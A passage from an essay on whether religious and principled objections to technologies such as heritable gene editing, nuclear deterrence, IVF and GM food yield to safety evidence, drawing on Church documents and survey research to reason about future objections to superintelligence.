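Most gene therapy changes cells that a patient cannot pass on. Heritable editing changes sperm, eggs or early embryos, so descendants may inherit the changes. In *Dignitas Personae*, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith accepts non-heritable therapy in principle, if the patient consents and the risk is proportionate to the illness. It rejects heritable editing, but only "in its current state".

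One reason it gives is that the risks are "considerable and as yet not fully controllable" and would fall on the patient's children. This objection holds only until the risks can be controlled. Another reason applies only to editing embryos, which requires IVF and is therefore subject to every Catholic objection to IVF. Making the editing perfectly safe would not weaken this second reason.

The congregation notes that doctors could also attempt heritable therapy on an adult. If they could safely correct a disease gene in the cells that produce a man's sperm, he and his wife could then conceive in the usual way, without IVF, and neither reason for objecting would apply. In 2004 the International Theological Commission had said more directly that heritable therapy would be acceptable in itself if not for the dangers and the reliance on reproductive technology.

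With enhancement, the congregation sets the risks aside and argues that attempts to improve the human gene pool would stigmatise people who lacked the favoured qualities and let some people impose their will on others. It calls this "an unjust domination of man over man", and says that anyone who tries to create a new type of human being is trying to take the Creator's place. Better laboratory results would not resolve these objections and might make them more urgent, since an enhancement that worked would tempt more parents.

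So far, most of the evidence on the safety of editing human embryos has been unfavourable. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Other researchers found that cutting an embryo's DNA can delete long stretches of it or a whole chromosome. In 2023 the organisers of an international summit on genome editing concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

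Later Vatican statements have reinforced the part of the objection that does not depend on risk. In his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis criticised people who ignore all limits when they experiment on living human embryos. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), which condemns surrogacy, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith says that a child has the right to a fully human origin, not an artificially induced one. Neither document withdraws the words "in its current state", but nobody will know whether the Vatican meant them as a real condition until heritable editing is safe.

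*Dignitas Personae* also raises a provisional objection that has nothing to do with danger to patients. Some researchers had proposed ways of producing cells like those of an embryo without making a true embryo, but the congregation was unsure whether the product might be an embryo. Until this doubt was resolved, it wanted people to remember John Paul II's principle that the "mere probability" of killing a human person is enough to justify an absolute ban. Scientists could remove this objection only with evidence about what they had made. A church that was unsure whether a machine was a person could reason in the same way.

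### Nuclear deterrence

A country practises nuclear deterrence when it keeps nuclear weapons to discourage attacks. Catholics have long found this troubling because the country seems to be threatening to kill huge numbers of civilians, which they believe is always wrong. But a country that disarms while others stay armed might invite an attack.

In 1982 John Paul II told a United Nations meeting on disarmament that in current conditions deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided countries treated it as a step towards disarmament and not as an end in itself. In their letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the American bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. The conditions were that its only purpose be to stop others from using nuclear weapons, that countries seek enough weapons to deter their rivals but not superiority over them, and that every new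 weapon be judged by whether it made disarmament more likely.

Both statements were permissions, but they depended on conditions, as a "not yet" objection does. Over the next 35 years no country used a nuclear weapon in war, and the world's stock of warheads fell from a peak of roughly 70,000 to about 15,000. Despite this safety record, the Church became less accepting of the weapons. In 2017 Pope Francis said that the threat to use them, "as well as their very possession", was to be firmly condemned. In Hiroshima two years later he called possessing them immoral.

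The absence of nuclear war was weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even with a 1% chance of war every year, the world would have had a 70% chance of avoiding one for 35 years. There were also narrow escapes. In September 1983, a few months after the American bishops published their letter, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Pope Francis cited the danger of accidental detonation when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons, so part of his case rested on consequences.

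The conditions John Paul II set for accepting nuclear deterrence matter at least as much. The nuclear powers had reduced their arsenals, but they kept modernising the rest and showed no sign of giving up deterrence. A 2014 Vatican paper argued that they had turned a temporary measure into a permanent policy, and that the Church's conditional acceptance no longer held. On this reading, Francis applied John Paul II's own test, which the nuclear powers had failed, and did not overturn his judgement.

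Francis did not present his condemnation simply as the result of that test. He also spoke of the humanitarian and environmental effects of any use of the weapons, and he may have thought that possession had been wrong all along. But this history should caution a developer who hopes churches will get used to superintelligence after a few decades without disaster, because a church that tolerates something on conditions may still hold it to those conditions.

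### Whether the stated ground predicted the outcome

| Case | Ground stated at the time | What happened next | What the tradition did | Did the ground predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation (Massey and other critics) | It is dangerous, and only God may inflict disease | 2.1% of inoculated patients died in Boston, against 14.7% of natural cases | Anglican bishops supported it within about 30 years | Yes for the danger, no for God's authority |
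| IVF (Catholic Church) | It replaces intercourse, makes a child a product and destroys embryos | Millions of births, and continuing loss of embryos | Upheld its rejection | Yes |
| IVF (Jewish and Sunni authorities) | It might confuse parentage or bring a third person into the marriage | Couples could use their own sperm and eggs | Mostly allowed it within marriage | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing (Catholic Church) | Present risks, the need for IVF, and domination through enhancement | Editing embryos remained unsafe | Upheld its rejection | Not yet tested |
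| Nuclear deterrence (Catholic Church) | Acceptable only as a step towards disarmament | No nuclear war, but no end to deterrence either | Condemned possession | Largely |

IVF is the most informative comparison because Catholics, Jews and Sunnis were judging the same procedure at about the same time. Their disagreement can be explained by their different views of what was wrong with the procedure, but not by differences in the medical evidence.

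Inoculation shows that intrinsic objections do not always survive good results, since Massey's faded within a generation or so. Perhaps few people had ever held it firmly. Many of Boston's ministers supported Mather from the start, and his father Increase, also a minister, argued that God gives people reason so that they can make discoveries like inoculation. Evidence can overcome an intrinsic objection much more easily when most of the tradition never shared it.

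### Three other explanations

Visible benefits were neither necessary nor sufficient for religious communities to accept a technology. Inoculation does fit the sceptical view that these communities accept whatever turns out to be useful and find the theology afterwards. Bostonians could compare death rates within a year, and the practice prepared the way for Edward Jenner's safer vaccine and, as *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* (Weiss and Esparza, 2015) recounts, for the eradication of the disease in 1977. But the Vatican still rejects IVF after millions of births, whereas Al-Azhar permitted it in 1980, when only a handful of children had been born this way anywhere.

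Central authority may explain more. A pope or a Vatican congregation can maintain a teaching that many Catholics dislike, whereas a Jewish couple whose rabbi forbids IVF may find another rabbi. *The reception of the Instruction Donum vitae* describes readers who agreed with much of what the congregation taught in 1987 but struggled to accept its refusal to let spouses use IVF. If Catholic theologians had settled the question separately, as rabbis and muftis do, many would probably have allowed IVF.

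This helps to explain why the Catholic ruling lasted, but not its content. The same central authority upheld its judgement on IVF for decades but replaced its judgement on deterrence in a single speech. Decentralised communities do not always become more permissive, either. Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, and in 2024, 46 years after Louise Brown was born, delegates to their annual meeting passed a resolution urging couples to use only reproductive technologies that respect the life of every embryo.

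The last explanation is that a community drops an objection when somebody persuades it to describe the act differently. Arbuthnot tried this with inoculation. Wagstaffe had complained that doctors never used to cause diseases on purpose, and Arbuthnot answered that they did so routinely. He called bleeding an artificial haemorrhage and purging an artificial diarrhoea, and said that a surgeon's wounds differed from accidental ones only in manner and intention. By this reasoning, inoculation usurped God's authority no more than ordinary medicine did.

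Supporters of IVF tried something similar by calling it a treatment for infertility. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith rejected this description. It counts a procedure as authentic treatment only if it removes the cause of the infertility, and couples who have a child by IVF are usually as infertile as before. A new description does not always work, and is less likely to when a tradition has already defined its objection precisely. Massey left Arbuthnot more room for argument because he never explained why a doctor who raised a blister was not also inflicting a disease.

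A new description can also make a judgement stricter. In 1982 a country that kept missiles could say that it was holding them on the way to disarmament. By 2017 the weapons were much the same, but it was hard to believe that their owners were still moving towards disarmament, and Francis condemned them simply for having the weapons.

It is hard to tell whether a new description of a practice changes people's minds or only gives them words for a change that has already happened. Critics of the Catholic theologians who narrowed the meaning of usury suspect the latter. In the case of inoculation, the argument appeared in 1722, before most people had accepted the practice, which is some evidence that it did more than justify a decision already made. But Jurin's figures were circulating within a few years, and nobody can now separate their effect from that of the argument.

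### How little four cases can prove

Three of the four cases have reached a result that can test the theory that an objection's stated ground predicts the outcome. The theory was right about two of them and about half of the third, inoculation. Random guessing would get all three fully right one time in eight.

The cases are not a representative sample either. They are famous, and disputes become famous partly because they end in a striking way. Three of them mainly concern the Catholic Church, which publishes its reasons in unusual detail and seldom admits to having changed its mind. Anyone classifying the objections today also knows how each dispute ended, and may call an objection intrinsic because it lasted.

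Other cases would give a different impression. The Anglican bishops at the Lambeth Conference condemned contraception in 1908, but in 1930 their successors allowed married couples to use it in some circumstances. New evidence of safety seems to have had little to do with the change. Popes have continued to condemn contraception, so this case makes central authority look more important than the other four do. Comstock, by contrast, gave up his intrinsic objections to genetically modified crops largely because he decided that the arguments for those objections were bad.

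Boylston could inoculate three people and wait before inoculating more, and a fertility clinic can treat one couple at a time. Developers may not be able to test superintelligence as gradually. Nuclear deterrence is the closest parallel, but it is only one case, and the Church was judging a policy that already existed.

A better test would start from a list of every technology that religious bodies had formally condemned, including those whose disputes are now forgotten. Someone who did not know how the disputes ended would then read each original condemnation and record whether safety evidence should have answered it.

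## Surveys and experiments on people who object on principle

Psychologists can ask people who object to a technology on principle what evidence would lead them to accept it. Much of the best research is about GM food, which Comstock first opposed and later defended. Many people say they would reject GM food whatever its benefits, but psychologists disagree about whether they mean it.

### "No matter how great the benefits"

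For *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed 1,022 Americans in the summer of 2013. The sample matched the population in age, gender and income. They excluded anyone who failed simple attention checks, such as whether they would rather eat a piece of fruit or a piece of paper, which left 859 people.

The participants agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this." Another was that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers counted people as absolute opponents if they opposed genetic engineering and also agreed with the second statement. They excluded 56 people who gave contradictory answers. Of the remaining 803 people, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering. Of these opponents, 366 (71%) were absolute opponents, which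 is 46% of the 803.

If the answers of these 366 people are taken literally, they hold a norm without exceptions, and no safety evidence could answer their objection. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), the same researchers, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, found even higher proportions in nationally representative samples from three countries, with 1,599 people in total. Among opponents, 81.3% in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France said they would prohibit the food regardless of risks and benefits. These people were also less willing than other opponents to eat it and more willing to campaign against it.

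So people who give the absolute answer do differ from other opponents, but another result from 2013 suggests that people give it rather easily. Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% of the people they could classify were absolutely opposed. It is hard to believe that so many Americans would let a village starve to save a dolphin. Most of them probably pictured careless tuna fishing and did not consider a famine.

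The researchers also tried to change people's minds. In a pilot study, they gave 355 online workers ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A and help end world hunger. One group read the arguments before answering the questions about absolute opposition, and a second group read them afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% in the first group and 35% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

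This is weak evidence of firmness. With so few participants, the result is compatible with no effect, but also with a fall of about 16 percentage points, or nearly half of the absolute opponents. Those opponents also found even the best arguments unpersuasive, so they did not come to believe in the benefits, and the pilot does not show what they would do if they did.

### Whether they mean it

Some people say they would oppose GM food whatever its benefits. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, called this "empty absolutism". They argued that people condemn GM food because they think it is harmful, and could not find a single pamphlet, book or website that condemned it while admitting that it did good. In their view, people who say they would oppose it regardless are guessing poorly how they would react in a world they cannot really imagine.

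Gray and Schein compared the question to asking whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but they would also be unable to imagine any benefits. The example partly undermines Gray and Schein's argument, though, because most of us would still say yes if someone described a benefit. Their point is more plausible for food. A woman who is sure that GM maize causes cancer can agree to ban it "no matter what" without seriously considering what she would think if it were harmless.

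Gray and Schein also reanalysed the 2013 data and found that the perceived danger of GM food predicted support for legal restrictions even more strongly among absolute opponents than among other people. If absolute opponents really ignored consequences, perceived danger should have little to do with which restrictions they want. By Gray and Schein's calculation, it also accounted for over 30 times as much of the variation in absolute opponents' support for restrictions as did disgust, the factor Scott and colleagues had emphasised.

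The figure of 30 is too high. People who find GM food disgusting also tend to think it dangerous, and the calculation attributes nearly all of this overlap to danger. When the overlap is divided between danger and disgust, danger is about four times as important as disgust across the whole sample.

A more serious problem is that the correlation does not establish Gray and Schein's claim. Scott and colleagues define an absolute value as one that people refuse to trade against other things, so someone can believe that torture does terrible harm and also that nothing could justify it. People who have already decided that GM food is wrong may also come to believe that it is dangerous, since few people like to think that something wrong is good for them. Their belief in the danger would then be a result of their moral conviction, not its cause.

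Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, took a third view. They questioned 130 University of Pennsylvania students in three rounds, three weeks apart, to keep them from guessing the purpose. In the first two rounds, the students rated their reactions to unpleasant events such as stepping in dog mess or seeing a cockroach. In the third, they said how much they agreed that GM foods should be restricted "no matter how great their benefits and how minor their risks", and answered the same question about nuclear power and embryonic stem cells.

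Students who were easily "creeped out" were somewhat more likely to oppose GM food absolutely (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match). A tendency to feel sick, gag or lose one's appetite was almost unrelated to such opposition (0.03). The researchers concluded that the feeling behind absolute opposition is fear of a vague and uncertain threat, not disgust. Scott and her co-authors still think it is disgust. If it is fear, an objection that sounds like a principle may be a worry about consequences that the person cannot put into words.

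Students who wanted restrictions on one of the three technologies also tended to want them on the other two. This fits a general unease about new technology better than a specific moral rule about food. But Royzman and colleagues asked about restrictions, whereas Scott and colleagues had asked about prohibition. A student could think nuclear power stations should always need a licence, however safe they become, without objecting to nuclear power on principle.

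Royzman and colleagues doubted that many people's absolutism was real. They thought the answers were strong opinions about danger, which people might revise when they met a powerful counterexample. Their study did not test this, and they relied instead on *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000). Baron and Leshner studied people who said some things should never be traded away. These people said, for example, that no economic gain could justify clearing an ancient forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples had "some effect" on these values.

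The kind of argument may also matter. Inbar, Scott and Rozin presented results at a 2019 conference under a title stating that most opposition to GM food in Europe and the United States is moral and "responds specifically to moral countering". If they are right, someone who thinks genetic engineering is unnatural is more likely to be persuaded by a reply about nature than by another safety report. Arbuthnot's defence of inoculation was a reply of this kind.

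Neither side has run the experiment that would settle the dispute, which is to convince absolute opponents that GM food is safe and useful and see how many still want to ban it. Until someone does, people who say they oppose it "no matter what" probably won't change their minds over a new safety report, but their answer is weak evidence that they hold a norm without exceptions. They may equally have an objection that could be outweighed but that they have never had to weigh against anything, or they may not believe that the technology could be safe.

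### Aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, measured a more specific objection that religious critics of superintelligence also make, which is that it involves playing God. In their first study, 82 Americans rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The second group tended to find a procedure less acceptable the more the first group saw it as playing God (a correlation of −0.50).

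A second study asked 365 people for both ratings on four issues. The correlation between them was −0.45 for GM organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for military drones and −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate. The drones were the closest any of these studies came to AI, since the researchers described them as firing missiles autonomously.

Waytz and Young then wrote a questionnaire to measure how much a person dislikes humans playing God in general. It has seven statements, including "playing God is morally wrong" and "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". Among 304 people, those with higher scores wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. They favoured more money for defence and prisons, so they did not want to cut all spending.

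High scorers also gave less when real money was involved, though the effects were small. In one study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which promotes genetically modified "golden rice". The researchers told them that the rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates had endorsed it. People who were more averse to playing God still tended to give more to the other charity.

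In another experiment, Waytz and Young tested whether greater safety makes a medical procedure more acceptable. They told 494 people about an established procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Participants thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God and rated it slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26 on a scale where 7 meant completely acceptable). The difference is tiny, and participants found both procedures acceptable, but the safer one ought to have been rated higher.

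Novelty seems to explain this, at least in science. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 903 people and included two ways of sentencing drug offenders, participants preferred the newer way of sentencing but still preferred the older medical procedure. These results support Kirkham's suspicion that much of what people call unnatural is only unfamiliar. An objection of this kind would last until people got used to the technology, rather than forever or until the technology was safe.

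Such an objection may be easy to weaken. In the last study, some people spent a few minutes describing a time when they or somebody they knew had played God, while others described cooking a meal. One person recalled deciding which garden insects to kill. The group that wrote about playing God then rated the 19 scientific procedures as more acceptable, at about 4.05 on average, compared with 3.82 for the other group. Someone with an exceptionless norm against cloning should not become more accepting of it after recalling such an event. But the average can rise even if the firmest objectors don't change their views, and the researchers excluded anybody who could not think of an example, which may have removed some of those objectors.

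### Religious belief and playing God

Waytz and Young asked participants how religious they were and whether they believed in God. They expected aversion to playing God to differ from religious conviction, and most of their results fit this. In most of the studies, religious belief did not account for the link between disliking playing God and condemning a technology. In the second study, religious people were no more likely than others to see the four practices as playing God. Where they did find a connection, believers usually judged more harshly.

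The golden rice study fits less well. Once the researchers controlled for religiosity, belief in God and politics together, they could no longer be confident that aversion to playing God affected donations. The questionnaire also makes it hard to separate this aversion from religious belief, because several of its statements mention God. An atheist may not know how to answer the statement that God should decide who lives and dies. If he disagrees because he thinks there is no God, his low score is weak evidence of whether he minds scientists overreaching.

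Being religious may not predict whether someone accuses AI developers of playing God. Scott and colleagues found that religiosity did not predict support for restrictions on GM food once they controlled for other differences between people. They suspected that conservatives value nature as God's creation, while liberals value it because they feel connected to it. If so, two people who give the same absolute answer in a survey could need quite different arguments to change their minds.

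### Which jobs AI may take

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed Americans to distinguish people who oppose AI in a job because it would do the job badly from people who would oppose it however well it did. They asked about 940 occupations, first with AI as it is now and then supposing that it outperformed people at lower cost.

The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% when Friis and Riley described an AI that was better and cheaper. Opposition therefore disappeared for two in five of the occupations where it had existed. It remained for 42% of all occupations, but Friis and Riley classed only 12% as morally off limits, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

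People in this study only had to imagine a better AI, whereas the GM pilot tried to persuade participants that real benefits existed. This may be why opposition fell so much more in this study. People can easily suppose during a survey that a machine is excellent, but they might be much more suspicious of a company that told them so. Performance is also different from safety, since a machine can be very good at a job and still be dangerous.

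In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, an article about the research, Riley advises businesses to consider where the public most values a "personal touch". The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard research group, similarly concludes that better AI does not guarantee broader acceptance. The Brentwood Statement suggests a similar view of AI replacing clergy.

But someone who would never accept a robot priest may have no objection to building superintelligence, because people can reserve a job for human beings even if a machine could do it. Friis and Riley's results are therefore better evidence about the objection to replacing human beings than about the objection to making a mind. They suggest that most Americans want to reserve a few roles for people and would judge AI in many others by how well it works.

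### "Never" and "not until proven safe" in the polls

In autumn 2025, shortly before publishing its Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This combined figure suits the institute's campaign for a prohibition, because both groups would support a ban today.

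The 64% figure combines the answers "not yet" and "never", so it doesn't show how many Americans object to superintelligence on principle. It would be a mistake to report either that 64% oppose it in principle or that 64% would accept a safe one.

Counting the people who chose "never" would still not show how many of them have an intrinsic objection. Some may object because of the consequences, either because they agree with Jones that nobody could ever control such a system or because they expect the companies to fake the proof. A pollster could find out by asking everyone who chose "never" whether they would still object, and why, if independent scientists had proved the system safe and the public could switch it off.

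No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported how these answers differ between religious and non-religious people, let alone between Catholics, evangelicals, Muslims and Jews. The studies of GM food and playing God are a poor substitute because they mostly measure religion on a single scale from "not at all religious" to "very religious". A devout Catholic who rejects IVF and a devout Sunni who accepts it would get the same score.

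Saying "never" to superintelligence in a survey also requires no sacrifice, and very few people who say it have yet had to give up anything for it. By contrast, couples who obey the Catholic Church's ban on IVF may never have children.
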